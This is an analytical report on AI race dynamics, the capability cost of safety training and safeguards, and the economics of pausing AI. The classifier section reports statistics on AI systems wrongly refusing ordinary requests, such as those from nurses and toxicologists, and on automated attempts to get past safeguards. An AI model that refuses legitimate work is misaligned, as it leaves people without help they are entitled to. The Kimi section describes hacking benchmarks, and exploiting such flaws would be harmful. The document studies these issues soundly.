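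They also find that if one firm can credibly commit to a slower, safer approach, its rivals should slow down too. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, is less optimistic. In Gan's model of three companies, when one company shows a little restraint, its rivals slow down only if the prize for leading is worth more than three times what each company would be worth without it. If the prize is smaller, they speed up.

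Gan also calculates how much a slower pace could reduce the risk of catastrophe, starting from a hypothetical scenario rather than a forecast. In the scenario, three racing companies take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A common rule that served the companies' joint interests would lengthen this to 69 months and cut the risk to 6%. If the rule could add no more than 12 months, the risk would be 47%. If there were no prize for speed, the companies would slow down on their own and the risk would fall to 12%. If they still competed for the prize but took full account of the danger their own research created, the risk would be 33%. These figures depend heavily on the initial 75%, but they suggest that making companies care more about disasters would not be enough while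 being first is so valuable.

### When companies might pace themselves

Purely selfish companies can hold back. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two firms that can change speed at any time while safety research advances at a fixed rate. Once the more capable firm gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits. They race if this risk is low, but if it is high they pace themselves so that safety research can keep up. At intermediate levels of risk, both racing and pacing are stable, and an agreement could help the firms coordinate on the better outcome.

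The risk may have to be very high, though. Suppose both firms' profits would grow by 20% a year if they raced at full speed, and by 10% if they kept to the pace of safety research. In the model, they are better off keeping to that pace only if racing carries a risk of disaster of more than about 10% a year. Most people would want them to slow down at a much lower risk. Firms would slow down at a lower risk if they also cared about the public's losses.

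Fudenberg and Koh find that secrecy makes pacing harder to sustain, because the longer a firm can hide its progress, the larger the lead it can build before its rival responds. By contrast, knowledge is dangerous in the 2013 model because teams choose their safety level only once, so they can use what they know to undercut each other but not to respond to cheating. Transparency is likely to be more useful in a race that lasts for years. Companies that keep their most powerful models in-house are harder for their rivals to trust.

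### What people did in a simulated race

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested whether people behave as these models predict. The study recruited 471 people online and included 338 in its main analysis. Participants played in pairs, each as a company in a technology race. In every round they chose between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid more. After the fifth round, each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The winner received a bonus worth £2 but, unlike the loser, could lose everything in a "setback". The chance of a setback rose with the winner's share of unsafe choices, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

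Participants chose the unsafe option 64% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, and about 56% of the time when it was 60% or 90%. Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that people would choose the unsafe option less often at 90% than at 60%, but the difference was negligible (0.03 standard deviations). The 10% group, which they added later, differed from the other two by about a third of a standard deviation. People's general willingness to take risks, measured with a choice of gambles, did not predict their behavior.

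The lack of response to a 90% risk is striking because unsafe play was often a poor strategy. In a race of average length against an opponent who always played safe, a player in that group could expect to earn 59 points by always playing safe too, but only about 12 by always choosing the unsafe option. Participants had passed a comprehension test, but some may still have misjudged the odds or cared more about winning than about the money.

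The best predictor of an unsafe choice was the opponent's previous move. The odds that a player would choose the unsafe option were about 2.4 times as high when the opponent had just chosen it. This fits the idea that companies copy their rivals' carelessness, and perhaps their caution too.

The evidence for the paper's title is weaker. When both players had just played safe, each step a player was ahead reduced their odds of an unsafe choice by about a quarter. This result was only just statistically significant, and it was no longer significant when the analysis left out first-round choices. After a player's own unsafe move, being ahead seemed, if anything, to make another one more likely. Fernández Domingos and Han had not planned these analyses in advance, and they caution against reading the results as cause and effect. The players were also strangers playing for £2, with no customers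 or regulators and no reputation to protect.

### If safety costs little speed, or accidents cost the company

All these models assume in some form that safer developers are slower. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the same trade-off in practice. It adds that several leading developers have voluntarily adopted common safety measures, but that there is little evidence of how well these work in the long term.

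Suppose instead that each unit of safety in the 2013 model reduces a team's speed by *k* units, so that the team's score is *c* − *ks*. The original model sets *k* at 1. By the same reasoning as before, the leader's safety level becomes *D*/(*ke*), again up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 1, halving *k* from 1 to 0.5 raises the leader's safety level from 0.3 to 0.6, as halving the enmity did. With the same lead and enmity, the leader can be completely safe if *k* is 0.3 or less. The race to the bottom disappears without any law or agreement if safety doesn't reduce speed, because no team then gains by cutting safety. If safety makes a team faster, a careless team is more likely to lose.

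How far safety work sets a company back in a race probably depends on the kind of work. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) points out that spending on safety is hard to separate from spending on product quality. For example, a company that stops its model from inventing legal cases makes it both safer and easier to sell. Fierce competition should therefore encourage companies to prevent many kinds of accidents. It gives them less reason to prevent rare catastrophes, because customers do not see that risk when they choose a product. Many reports describe leading companies rushing their tests for dangerous abilities.

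Being first may also be worth less than the models assume. Askell and colleagues acknowledge that later entrants often do better, because they can copy the first entrant's research and learn from its mistakes. They present their analysis as a pessimistic scenario in which being first brings at least a moderate advantage.

More productive safety work, however, could speed up frontier AI by making companies less afraid to move fast. In Gan's model, if safety research becomes 25% more productive, the risk would fall from 75% to 63% at an unchanged pace. But the companies respond by putting 61% of their computing power into making models more capable, up from 50%, and the risk falls only to 66%. Most of the safety benefit remains, but some of it is traded for faster progress.

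In the 2013 model, a disaster is equally bad for everyone, whoever causes it. Liability would change that by adding a cost, *L*, for the responsible team, perhaps in damages. Undercutting the leader then becomes riskier, and the leader's safety level rises to (*D* + *L* + *DL*)/(*e* + *L*). With a lead of 0.3, an enmity of 1 and an *L* of 1 (as much as a success would have been worth), the safety level rises from 0.3 to 0.8 and the chance of disaster falls from 70% to 20%.

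This works only if the company owns enough to pay and a court can make it pay. Askell and colleagues note that liability is of little use if an accident is catastrophic or technology moves faster than the law. The experiment gives another reason for caution. The risk fell entirely on the player who created it, and people still chose the unsafe option more than half the time. Companies may calculate more carefully than people playing for £2, but they also have much more to gain by winning.

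### Could safety research put careless companies ahead?

Some people who work on AI safety worry that their research could backfire if companies don't have to use it. Suppose researchers show that a new safeguard is necessary. Careful companies adopt it and slow down, while careless ones ignore it. The careless companies then attract more investment, and their better models help them build the next ones, so their lead grows. The leading company would be more reckless than if the research had never been done. People who make this argument usually want more effort put into regulation, which would slow everyone down.

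The weakest premise is that careful companies progress more slowly. Safety work can plausibly slow a company when a safeguard takes up computing power or a failed test forces it to retrain a model. A company can also lose revenue by refusing a contract, as Anthropic did with the Defense Department. But the leading companies have had models of similar ability despite their different attitudes to safety, so caution has apparently not held any of them back enough to decide the race. The argument also leaves out research that lets companies improve safety with less sacrifice. Even a careless company, which has no reason to accept a two-month delay for a safeguard, may well adopt a training method that makes its model both safer and more useful.

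Even where the premise is true, the research may still do more good than harm. A careful company that falls slightly behind may still build safer models for millions of people, and regulators can't require a safeguard that nobody has invented. The argument is strongest for expensive safeguards against catastrophes when the leading companies are nearly level, because a small delay could change who is in front.

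## What safety training and safeguards cost a model, measured since 2021

In the race models, a developer's temptation to cut safety depends on how much safety work slows it down, which theorists had to guess. Since 2021 researchers have measured one part of that slowdown, the loss of ability called the performance tax, by testing models before and after applying a safety method. The results range from a gain in ability to the loss of half a model's reasoning score. Much of the difference probably arises because some methods mainly teach a model to help people and others teach it to refuse.

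### The first measurements, 2021 to 2023

The earliest of these experiments involved little training. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) placed a text of about 4,600 words before each question they gave to seven of Anthropic's language models. The text contained 14 invented conversations in which an assistant was always polite, helpful and accurate. The models ranged from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training.

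On two tests of writing short computer programs, the smaller models did worse with the text, while the models with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters did noticeably better. On Lambada, a test of guessing the last word of a passage, the text slightly lowered scores, by about the same amount for large and small models. That loss hardly matters, because changing the format of the questions changed the scores far more.

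A model given a long text must process it again with every question. Askell and colleagues therefore also trained models to make the same predictions without the text as they had made with it. This training takes extra computation during development but avoids the repeated processing. People who compared the answers preferred those produced with the text about 53% of the time, so quality fell slightly without it. The researchers warned that stronger safety measures might have greater drawbacks than a polite example did.

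OpenAI trained InstructGPT, its early instruction-following model, with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, people compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict which answers they prefer, and developers train the first model to score well with the second. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports that the process made the model worse than GPT-3 at some public tests of reading comprehension, common sense and translation from French. OpenAI recovered most of the lost performance by mixing in more training on the kind of text GPT-3 had originally learned from. People liked the resulting model's answers as much as those of the version without the added text.

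In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai and colleagues, also at Anthropic, found that RLHF made small models worse on a wide variety of tests but could benefit large ones. Models with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters improved on tests that gave them no worked examples, and did as well as before on tests that gave them a few. RLHF also improved the programming of models that had already had extra training on code. Because a worked example also shows a model what the task is, the pattern suggests that RLHF made existing abilities easier to use more than it added new ones.

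In *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023) trained OpenLLaMA-3B, a small open model with 3 billion parameters, to give more helpful and harmless answers. As its answers improved, its reading comprehension and translation kept getting worse, while its common sense improved at first and then declined. This looks like forgetting, in which a model learning one thing overwrites part of what it learned before.

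The best remedy they found was to set each parameter to a number between its values before and after RLHF. If the training moved a parameter from 0.2 to 0.6, a halfway average would set it to 0.4. Averaging balanced good answers and retained abilities better than nearly all the more elaborate methods they tried, such as penalizing large changes to the model. It also beat retraining on old text in two of three tests, although the retraining used up to four times as much old text as RLHF data.

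Lin and colleagues then improved the method by averaging different layers of a model in different proportions. On Zephyr-7B-β, a 7-billion-parameter model that other developers had already aligned, this raised the reading score from 37.5 to 38.9 and the translation score from 36.6 to 37.2. The share of its answers that a GPT-4 judge preferred to GPT-4's rose from 8.1% to 9.3%. Since both the model's abilities and its preference rating improved, part of the alignment tax had been avoidable, though the method did not remove all of it.

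### What refusals cost reasoning models

The worst result so far came from reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) started with s1.1-32B, an open 32-billion-parameter model that other researchers had trained to reason. They trained it further on 1,000 harmful questions, each paired with a refusal. One version used immediate refusals, all with the same short thought, and the other used the SafeChain dataset, in which a long chain of thought came before each refusal.

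The measure of reasoning was the average score on a mathematics competition, a set of school and competition mathematics problems, and a test of graduate-level science. The measure of harm was the number of harmful answers to 1,000 harmful questions.

| Version of the model | Average reasoning score | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 63.4% | 60.4% |
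| After training on immediate refusals | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| After training on reasoned refusals | 56.3% | 30.8% |

Training on immediate refusals made the model almost completely safe by this measure, but it cut the reasoning score by about half and left the model worse at reasoning than before it had learned to reason. Training on reasoned refusals lowered the score by only about a ninth, but it removed only half the harmful answers. The table also shows that learning to reason had made the model less safe, more than tripling the rate of harmful answers.

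The safety training took about 10 minutes on eight chips for the immediate refusals and 15 for the reasoned ones. A company that looked only at the development tax would have concluded that the training needed almost no extra resources.

Huang and colleagues repeated the experiment on two other reasoning models of the same size. After training on the reasoned refusals, LIMO32B's science score fell from 49.5% to 41.4%, and its rate of harmful answers rose slightly, from 29.5% to 30.5%. The other model, from DeepSeek, lost only one point on the science test, and its rate of harmful answers fell from 50.7% to 42.1%. A larger DeepSeek model had written the reasoned refusals, and the researchers suspect that training does less damage when the training text resembles what a model already writes.

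They concluded that the trade-off seemed unavoidable when safety training comes after reasoning training. That is a fair description of their results, but the method was crude. They trained the model only on refusals, five times over, without the ordinary text that OpenAI had mixed in three years earlier. Some of the losses are also less precise than they look. The mathematics competition has only 30 questions, so the fall from 40% to 30% after training on the reasoned refusals was a difference of three answers.

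Later work mostly supports the idea that the loss depends on the method. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes freezing the parameters most important for reasoning while the model learns to refuse. It also cites a study in which safety examples with shorter chains of thought gave a better balance. But in Huang and colleagues' experiment the shortest chains damaged reasoning most, so the loss probably doesn't depend on length alone. *SAVeR²* (2026) proposes teaching a model to reason about safety first, then selecting training examples of moderate difficulty, and finally rewarding answers whose quality developers can check. A survey, *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), recommends measuring safety, people's preferences and usefulness together, and not assuming that some loss is unavoidable.

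Averaging test scores can also hide a loss in one skill. *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models* (2026) averages a model's scores on several general tests and subtracts the average after alignment from the average before. By that formula, a model that loses 10 points in mathematics and gains 10 in reading comprehension has an alignment tax of zero. A customer who wants summaries might accept that result, but an AI company that uses the model for research would not. A loss in mathematics or programming matters much more to the pace of frontier AI than a loss in translation.

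### Why some skills suffer more than others

*What Is the Alignment Tax?* (Young, 2026) explains these differences geometrically. A model represents the text it is working on as a long list of numbers, which can be pictured as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Suppose that moving this point in one direction makes the model safer, and moving it in another makes it better at programming. If the two directions are at right angles, a developer can make the model safer without affecting its programming, but if they overlap, a change in one affects the other.

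Young defines the tax rate for a single skill as τ = cos²α, where α is the angle between the two directions. Training can move the model only a limited distance, *B*, because developers usually penalize large changes. If the skill must stay exactly as it was, they can gain at most *B*√(1 − τ) in safety.

At 90 degrees, τ is 0 and the developer can have all the safety that the distance allows. That share falls to 87% at 60 degrees, where τ is 0.25, and to half at 30 degrees, where τ is 0.75. When the developer has several skills to protect, τ measures how much of the safety direction lies within the space that the skills' directions span. It can be less than the sum of the separate rates, because the skills also overlap with each other.

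Young's interpretation of this rate has a problem. Squaring the cosine removes its sign, so angles of 60 and 120 degrees both give a τ of 0.25 despite having opposite effects. If the developer ignores the skill and moves the model the whole distance toward safety, the skill improves by half of *B* at 60 degrees and declines by half of *B* at 120. By the paper's formula, safety and ability would rise together at zero degrees, and the worst case would be 180. Yet Young treats an angle near zero as the hardest case, in which any gain in safety brings almost as large a loss of ability. The tax rate therefore measures how much safety a developer gives up to hold a skill constant, but not whether safety training will damage or improve that skill.

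The theory is more useful on the question of model size. Young treats part of the overlap as accidental, the result of fitting many unrelated skills into a limited number of dimensions. If the skills' directions are random, 100 unrelated skills add about 0.1 to the tax rate in a model with 1,000 dimensions, and about 0.01 in one with 10,000. This would fit Bai and colleagues' finding of a severe tax only in small models, though another possible reason is that small models handle new instructions poorly.

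The other part comes from the tasks themselves and would not shrink in larger models. Persuasive writing and manipulation both require a sense of what people believe and which framing will move them. Advanced chemistry is useful for making both medicines and poisons. If a safe model must be unable to manipulate or poison anyone, it may lose some legitimate skill at any size.

Young suggests telling the two parts apart by measuring the tax on each skill across a family of models of increasing size. The tax is an engineering problem if it falls as models grow, but reflects a real conflict between safety and that skill if it levels off. Developers might also predict which skills will suffer by measuring the angles between the directions for safety and for each skill before training. But the paper contains no experiments, and it assumes that models represent safety and skills as straight directions,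 which may hold only for small changes.

Mou and colleagues (2025) restricted safety training to a small set of directions and kept the model's ability within 1% of its original level. Niu and colleagues (2026) allowed only changes meant to leave other abilities intact, and their model lost less than 1% on most tests. The exceptions were mathematics and programming, the skills that matter most for AI research, so safety training could slow frontier progress even if the average loss is small.

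### Classifiers and wrongly refused requests

Some safeguards monitor how people use a model without changing the model itself. Anthropic's constitutional classifiers are separate models that screen requests and answers and block exchanges about subjects such as chemical weapons. In 2025 Anthropic reported that the first version cut the success rate of automated attempts to get around the safeguards from 86% to 4.4%. It also added 23.7% to the computing needed to run the model and raised the share of ordinary requests refused by 0.38 percentage points.

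In January 2026, Anthropic described a version that needs less computing. A small detector, which adds almost no computing itself, monitors the model's internal activity during every exchange and passes only suspicious ones to a larger classifier. This lowered the extra computing to about 1% and the refusal rate on ordinary traffic to 0.05%.

For a company that spends $100 million a year running its model, the first version of the safeguard would add $23.7 million and the later version about $1 million. With the later version, the same computers could serve about 22% more requests than with the first, or the company could spend the savings on research. Out of a million ordinary requests, the first version would wrongly refuse about 3,800 and the later one about 500. This is one of the clearest cases of research reducing a safety tax. The reduction took about a year, and Anthropic could make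 it without asking its rivals to accept the same cost.

The usual measurements can easily miss wrong refusals. A mathematics test contains nothing that a model would refuse, so a model can keep its full score while turning away nurses who ask about overdoses. Leike similarly writes in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* that people's preference for InstructGPT over GPT-3 does not reflect content restrictions, which could carry a tax of their own if a model declines legitimate requests. Averages also hide differences between users. An overall rate of 0.05% is negligible for most customers, but wrong refusals could be a serious obstacle for a toxicologist, whose ordinary work looks like the misuse a classifier is meant to catch.

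### Kimi K3.1 Pro and the loss of a dangerous skill

Most published measurements come from models much smaller than frontier models. A more recent measurement concerns Kimi K3.1 Pro, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in October 2026. It has about 3 trillion parameters, roughly 90 times as many as the models Huang and colleagues tested. Moonshot planned to publish the model's weights, the files that let anyone run and modify it. The company would then no longer be able to monitor the model's use, and users would be able to remove its refusals.

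Moonshot noticed that its model was getting better at hacking as training went on. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), the company traced the skill to security material in the general training data and security tasks in reinforcement learning. It removed both when training the version it released, but kept ordinary programming tasks. A model is harder to misuse if it never learned a skill than if it was trained to refuse to use it.

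Moonshot then compared the released model with a version trained without the cuts. In its test, a model receives a program, its source code and a short hint, and must use a recently disclosed flaw to run code of its own choosing. The programs include the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. Constantin (2026) reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that the version without the cuts solved 90.5% of the tasks and the released model solved 81%. The previous model, Kimi K3, had solved 33.3%.

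Without the cuts, the score would have risen by 57.2 points instead of 47.7, so Moonshot gave up 9.5 points, or about a sixth of the gain. That loss doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. But an attacker who can try many targets probably cares little about this difference, and the released model is still far better at hacking than its predecessor.

*Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), confirms that much of the skill remains. AISI found in December that the released Kimi K3.1 Pro did about as well on three simulated networks as Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model from June 2026. No earlier model with published weights had reached that level.

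*Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (Baptista, 2026) reports that Moonshot's stated aim was only to keep its published weights from advancing the limit of AI hacking ability. The cut may have been enough to meet that standard, since closed models were already more capable. Even DeepSeek's rival open model scored 85.7% on the same test, according to Moonshot. However, the standard gets weaker whenever other companies' models get better at hacking.

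Removing some hacking material seems to have done little harm to Kimi K3.1 Pro's other abilities. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of AI programming agents, it scored 65.7%, just behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4% and ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 58.2%. These scores don't measure the performance tax, because that would require the programming score of the same model with the material left in. They show only that a company can remove some hacking material and still release a programming model close to the best.

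A safeguard that removes part of a dangerous skill is meant to do so, so the loss isn't obviously a drawback. Counting it as one would make every successful safeguard look harmful. But people who defend software also need to find flaws before attackers do, and Moonshot itself argues that open models help organizations check old programs that hardly anyone examines. The safeguard harms these defenders if they miss a flaw with the released model that they would have found with the model before its skill was reduced.

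A fair measure of the loss would count only the legitimate work that people can no longer do, not the attacks. Nobody can calculate this precisely because the 9.5 points include both, but the distinction still helps in judging the effect on AI progress. Removing a model's ability to break into the Linux kernel should barely slow research, since a company can build a better language model without it. Research would slow a great deal if models lost general programming ability, because they now write much of the code at AI companies.

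### When safety methods make a better product

There is a good case that safety research has added more ability than it has removed. RLHF began partly as a safety method. In 2017, Christiano, Leike and colleagues showed that a system could learn a goal from human comparisons. The method then helped turn language models from programs that continued text into assistants that answered questions.

Leike reported in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* that people preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion, even when GPT-3 was given a few worked examples. The smaller model was also much cheaper to run. Most of OpenAI's customers chose InstructGPT over models of similar size without its alignment training, and Leike thought they would do so even if OpenAI spent much more computing on the alternatives. He judged that the performance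 tax was strongly negative for most uses, meaning that the training improved performance.

This evidence is convincing for training that makes a model try to do what people ask, but weaker for training that makes it refuse. Bai and colleagues found that helpfulness and harmlessness conflicted, although larger models combined them better. InstructGPT's gain and the collapse in Huang and colleagues' experiment are compatible because OpenAI taught a model to follow instructions, while Huang and colleagues taught one to reject them. Customers will pay for training that makes a model follow instructions, but training it to refuse often protects people other than the customer.

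A safety method that makes models more useful can also speed up frontier AI development, because the extra revenue buys computers for training the next model. People who want slower progress may therefore not welcome the gain in usefulness.

Some apparent safety gains only reflect gains in general ability. *Safetywashing* (Ren et al., 2024) tested dozens of language models on general abilities, combined each model's results into a single score, and compared that score with the model's results on various safety tests. Many of the safety results closely followed the general score, so a company could report progress on safety when it had only made its model more capable. On tests of knowledge useful for weapons, however, more capable models looked more dangerous.

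Askell and colleagues at Anthropic did not try to separate alignment from ability in the comparisons they wrote in 2021, and larger models did somewhat better on them even without the polite example text. They suspected that their honesty questions depended most on ability, because a model that knows more can give more accurate answers. They also found it ironic that their models scored best on honesty, since the same models made things up in conversation.

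This weakens some claims that models can be made safer without a tradeoff. If a safety test mostly measures general ability, higher scores on both that test and general tests are evidence only that the model became more able. The strongest evidence that safety requires no tradeoff would be a method that improved behavior on a test where more capable models normally do worse, and left general ability unchanged. The classifiers come close, because they sharply reduce misuse and the later version adds only about 1% more computing.

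### How the tax may change as models improve

All these figures describe particular models at particular times, and the safety tax may be very different for later models. A safety tax function describes how much safety work a technology needs at each level of capability. One way to express it is the total spent on making the technology safe divided by the total spent on making it powerful.

Some safety problems have a lasting solution. Once builders had fire-resistant materials, they could use them in much larger buildings without solving the problem again. The need for safety work then levels off, and the ratio of safety spending to capability spending falls as work on capability continues. Other problems grow with the technology. Computer security has never been finished because each new kind of software gives attackers new ways in. Most technologies have some of both, with a hard problem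 to solve at some point and a smaller amount of ongoing work.

The ratio might therefore rise and then fall. In an invented example, a technology needs $50 million of safety work by the time developers have spent $1 billion on its capability, a tax of 5%. By $10 billion it needs $4 billion, a tax of 40%. Researchers then find a lasting solution, and by $100 billion it needs only $5 billion, a tax of 5% again. A company that always spent 10% on safety would spend enough at the beginning and the end but far too little in the middle.

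This pattern would be a problem for a responsibility norm, because companies might keep the norm for years while it required little sacrifice and build up a good record, then face a much larger sacrifice just when the danger was greatest. Some people who think about AI in these terms expect the sacrifice to be largest when AI is mildly or moderately more capable than humans. The measurements since 2021 can't confirm or refute this, since they mostly concern harms that people can easily recognize, such as an answer that explains how to make a weapon.

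Safety is also a matter of degree, so each level of risk has its own curve. Keeping the risk of disaster below 1% would take more work at every level of capability than keeping it below 10%. When engineers understand a problem well, they can often lower the risk with some extra redundancy, so the curves lie close together. Nobody knows how far apart they are for AI, so a company that accepts a tax of 20% might be safe by a wide margin or not safe at all.

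Leike thinks developers could accept a very high performance tax on AI systems that do alignment research, because those systems don't have to compete for customers. If the research would otherwise use 1% as much computing as developing the next model, a tax of 1,000% would raise that to 11%, which a company could still supply. He adds that the tax on each new generation must not be much higher than on the last, or the increases will compound.

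Delays are harder to overcome than extra computing needs. A safe system that needs ten times the computing can still do the work, but one that arrives after the next dangerous model is too late. Leike wrote that if alignment research could not keep up, developers would have to slow or pause AI progress, which he expected to be very difficult to coordinate.

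## The 2023 call for a pause, and what a delay costs and buys

The best-known attempt to coordinate a pause was *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter published by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, in March 2023, the month OpenAI released GPT-4. The signatories asked every AI lab to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They wanted labs and outside experts to use the time to write shared safety rules, and they wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the labs refused. They did not ask for a halt to AI research in general.

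Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, was among hundreds of early signatories, according to Mila's *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter* (2023). Others included computer scientist Stuart Russell, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and Elon Musk. More than 30,000 people eventually signed.

No major lab announced a pause. In April, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time, but that the letter lacked technical nuance. Google said in May that it was training its Gemini model, and Musk announced a new AI company, xAI, in July. Governments became more active on AI that year, but it is unclear how much the letter contributed.

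The request was more specific than most responsibility norms, since it named a model and a number of months. But OpenAI had not disclosed how much computing GPT-4 took, so a rival could not be sure whether the request covered its next model. The models of an AI race suggest that companies did not adopt the norm because each would have given up a lot with no assurance that the others would stop.

### The arguments of 2023

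Supporters mainly wanted safety research and the law to catch up. Six months was very little time for lawmakers, since the European Union took about three years to pass its AI Act after the European Commission proposed it. Researchers could have done more with six months, because GPT-4 was new and they had barely begun to study it.

Opponents replied that chips and ideas would pile up during a pause, creating an "overhang", and that progress would jump when developers used them all at once afterward. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, cites an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months. If research continued at that rate, developers could do about 1.7 times as much with the same chips after a six-month pause, and eight times as much after a two-year pause.

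In the simplest case, though, an overhang can only cancel the delay, because the jump takes developers to where they would have been without the pause. They might not even get that far, since they would learn less without large training runs and have less reason to buy chips. The greater loss is that people would have had no chance to get used to the models in between. That is a good argument against a long pause, but a weak one against a six-month pause.

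*Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve*, by the AI safety company Conjecture, quotes a related argument by Paul Christiano about safety research. He thought avoiding RLHF would lead people to underestimate AI for longer, which would slow progress now but speed it up later. Conjecture replied that progress is exponential, so a small gain now could bring a lethal system significantly closer. That seems overstated if growth is steady, because a one-off gain of 10% then brings every later milestone forward only by the time it takes to grow 10%.

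Another objection was that careful companies would stop and careless ones would not. The signatories had tried to answer it by asking all labs to stop together, and governments to step in if they didn't, but many people thought such coordination hopeless. A few months before the letter, AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* had complained that people who feared AI might take over the world tended to dismiss the idea of slowing it down without much thought.

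OpenAI argued in February 2023 that releasing a series of gradually more powerful systems would give society time to adapt and reveal problems that developers had not foreseen. This is a good reason to release an existing model, at least when its failures are small enough to learn from. It is less clearly a reason to train the next one immediately, because the public could have kept learning from GPT-4 during a pause. OpenAI had also written that leading developers might at some point need to limit the growth of computing for new models, and the signatories quoted this and replied that the time had come.

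In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, published that October, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen argued that any slowdown of AI would lead to deaths that AI could have prevented, which he described as "a form of murder". He had already called the idea that AI might decide to kill everyone a category error, so he saw no deaths from AI to weigh against these. Anyone who takes that possibility seriously has to compare the deaths a delay might cause with those it might prevent.

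### What one year of delay is worth

A delay is worthwhile if

Δ*p* × *V* > *B*

where Δ*p* is the fall in the chance of catastrophe that the delay brings about, *V* is the value that a catastrophe would destroy, and *B* is the benefit that people lose by waiting.

Suppose a catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people alive, and a safe, extremely capable AI would prevent all of the roughly 60 million deaths that now occur each year. This is about the most generous assumption possible for Andreessen's side. A one-year delay then costs 60 million lives. (Strictly it costs somewhat less, because people lose these benefits only if the AI would have turned out to be safe.)

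If a year of safety work lowers the chance of catastrophe from 20% to 18%, it saves 160 million lives on average, and the delay is clearly worthwhile. If it lowers the chance only to 19.8%, it saves 16 million, and the delay does more harm than good. The initial risk is the same in both cases, so whether to wait depends on how much the year's work reduces it. A high risk alone does not justify waiting if nobody can use the time to lower it.

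If AI would prevent only a tenth of deaths, a year's delay would lead to 6 million deaths that AI would have prevented, and even the smaller improvement would be worth waiting for. Andreessen's argument therefore depends on AI saving a great many lives soon. That was hard to believe of the models labs would have trained in mid-2023, but it is easier to believe of AI that surpasses human scientists.

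Counting future generations raises *V*. Suppose a year's delay lowers the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 4.5%. That saves 40 million lives on average, fewer than the 60 million lost to the delay. Also counting 8 billion future people who would never be born after a catastrophe doubles the gain to 80 million, which makes the delay worthwhile.

### How much risk is growth worth?

Economists have studied the starker choice between using a dangerous AI and doing without it. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the Stanford economist Jones (2023) supposes that AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year, but that each year of using it carries a 1% chance of killing everyone. Jones stresses that the risk figure is made up.

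The answer depends on how much people value a year of life compared with a year's consumption. For an average American, Jones puts a year of life at about $250,000 and annual consumption at about $40,000, a ratio of roughly 6. Another year of AI adds 10% to consumption and costs 1% of the value of life, so it is worthwhile if the ratio is below 10 (10% divided by 1%). The ratio rises as people get richer, because an extra dollar matters less to them but staying alive matters just as much.

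The ratio rises faster if the value people get from extra consumption falls off more quickly. Under logarithmic utility, where each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being, consumption has to grow 55-fold before the ratio reaches 10. That takes 40 years of AI, with a one-in-three chance of extinction along the way. If the value of extra consumption falls off faster than that, as economists often assume, the ratio reaches 10 after consumption has grown by only 57%. People should then stop using AI after four and a half years, having accepted a 4% risk of extinction. If AI carries a 2% risk a year instead of 1%, the limit falls from 10 to 5. Americans are already above that, so they should not use AI at all.

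These results favor caution unless AI also extends lives. In a second version of the model, the risk comes all at once. People for whom extra money loses value at the faster rate would accept at most a 4.9% chance of extinction for 10% growth, and at most 7.1% even for infinite wealth. If AI brought 10% growth and raised life expectancy from 100 to 200 years, they would accept up to 29%. This is because extra wealth matters less as people get richer, while extra years of life compensate directly for the years at risk.

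The model leaves open whose preferences should count. Jones said in SIEPR's *At what point do we decide AI’s risks outweigh its promise?* that the entrepreneurs who design AI may be more willing than the average person to take such gambles.

Giving more weight to the future can raise or lower the acceptable risk. In the case of infinite wealth, the acceptable risk falls from 7.1% to 3.1% if AI does not extend lives, because extinction would be a greater loss. But if AI halves the death rate, the acceptable risk rises from about 30% to 91%, because every later generation would live longer too.

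Jones's figure of 91% comes from comparing using AI with never using it, so it shouldn't be used against a pause. A society that waits ten years and then builds a safe AI still gets nearly all of the future with AI. Jones acknowledges that it may be best to delay while people can still reduce the risk. Houlden (2024), in an extension of *The AI Dilemma*, adds a pause for safety work and allows for growth without AI, which weakens the case for accepting a high risk.

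Money can also buy safety, perhaps without any delay. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) notes that US agencies value a life at about $10 million. At that value, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per person. If the risk is 1% over ten years and spending could remove half of it, the best amount to spend is 15.8% of GDP a year. Counting one future generation raises this to 29.5%.

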